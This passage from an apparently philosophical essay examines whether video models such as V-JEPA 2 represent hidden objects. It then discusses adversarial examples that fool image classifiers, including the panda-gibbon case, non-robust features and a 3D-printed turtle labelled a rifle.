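However, prediction error may not measure surprise at the impossible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible on the platform but impossible over the gap, yet V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases. If they had tested only the gap, the model would have seemed to understand physics. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the error across the whole picture with the error at the place where the impossible event occurred. For one small model, the two measures led to different conclusions on 28.7% of pairs.

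A more direct test examines what the model predicts for the hidden region. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns video into activations, and a predictor, which fills in activations for the parts the encoder did not receive. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball and checked whether the prediction was closer to the encoder's activations for a scene with the ball or without it. The prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first and in none about a quarter of a second later, although a weak trace of the ball remained.

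The network clearly carried information about the ball that it hardly used. After a box closed, a probe could tell from the encoder's activations whether it held a ball, with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. But half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

After 3,000 steps of further training on artificial scenes with boxes, the predictor predicted the ball every time. Its IntPhys score rose from 84% to 93%, but similar training without boxes raised that score just as much. In another test, the retrained predictor kept filling in the ball for over a second, even though the end of the video showed that it was gone. These results come from one family of models and simple computer-generated scenes.

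Models that generate video have a related problem. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) had models start a process, such as an air mattress deflating, then hide it and show it again. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro succeeded in fewer than 10% of tasks. In one comparison, the process moved forward in 85% of the videos when it stayed visible and in 17% when something hid it. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 23 models. If a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, it is often still on the floor when the camera turns back.

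One remedy is to keep the object in another observer's view. *World Observer* (2026) describes a system that generates additional observers' views along with the main one, and reports that objects then keep their identity and keep moving while outside the main view. George Berkeley, who held that objects exist only when someone perceives them, similarly relied on God to perceive them when no person did. Training on scenes with hidden and solid objects can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way, and 20 human raters ranked it third of 14 models, though a ranking doesn't measure how often it was right.

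These failures are a real difference between people and current video models, but they don't show that a model's states are only about pixels while an object is in view. A person could see a ball and have no expectations about it once it was hidden. The difference also doesn't come from the kind of signal, because the same pixels produced very different expectations after a little more training.

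### Images altered to fool a classifier

People seldom notice when the colours of a picture's pixels are slightly off, but such small differences can change how a classifier labels the picture. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 58% confidence and changed its pixel values by amounts too small to see. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

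Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. Suppose a classifier's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . If we change each value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, three per pixel. If ε is 0.004 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score rises by about 6, although each change adds only a tiny fraction of that.

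This looks like a machine's illusion. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the network may be responding to something real:

1. They altered ordinary pictures so that a classifier put each one in a randomly chosen wrong category. A picture of a dog, for example, might count as a cat.
2. They relabelled the pictures to match, so that the altered dog now had the label "cat".
3. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and labels, which look simply wrong to a person.
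4. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The new classifier chose among ten categories and was correct about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could have learned to do this only from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. People ignore these patterns, but they are useful for telling cats from dogs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some of them may be more like lens flare, which results from how the system processes light but can still carry information about the scene.

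Whether the classifier is mistaken about the altered dog therefore depends on what its state represents. The state is correct if it represents the pattern, which is in the picture, and wrong if it represents a cat. The same choice arises for the frog, whose state could represent food or small dark things. Training rewarded the classifier for matching labels that people had given to pictures of cats, which favours the cat reading, but ordinary pictures contained the pattern and the cat together. One could say that the classifier's response to the altered dog is just what we should expect, as Austin said of the stick, but the picture still contains no cat.

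A person who suspects that a stick in water only looks bent can measure it or take it out. A classifier that receives a single picture can do neither, and more pictures from other angles would not always help. Anish Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from nearly every angle. A robot that picked up the turtle and tried to use it as a rifle might discover the mistake.
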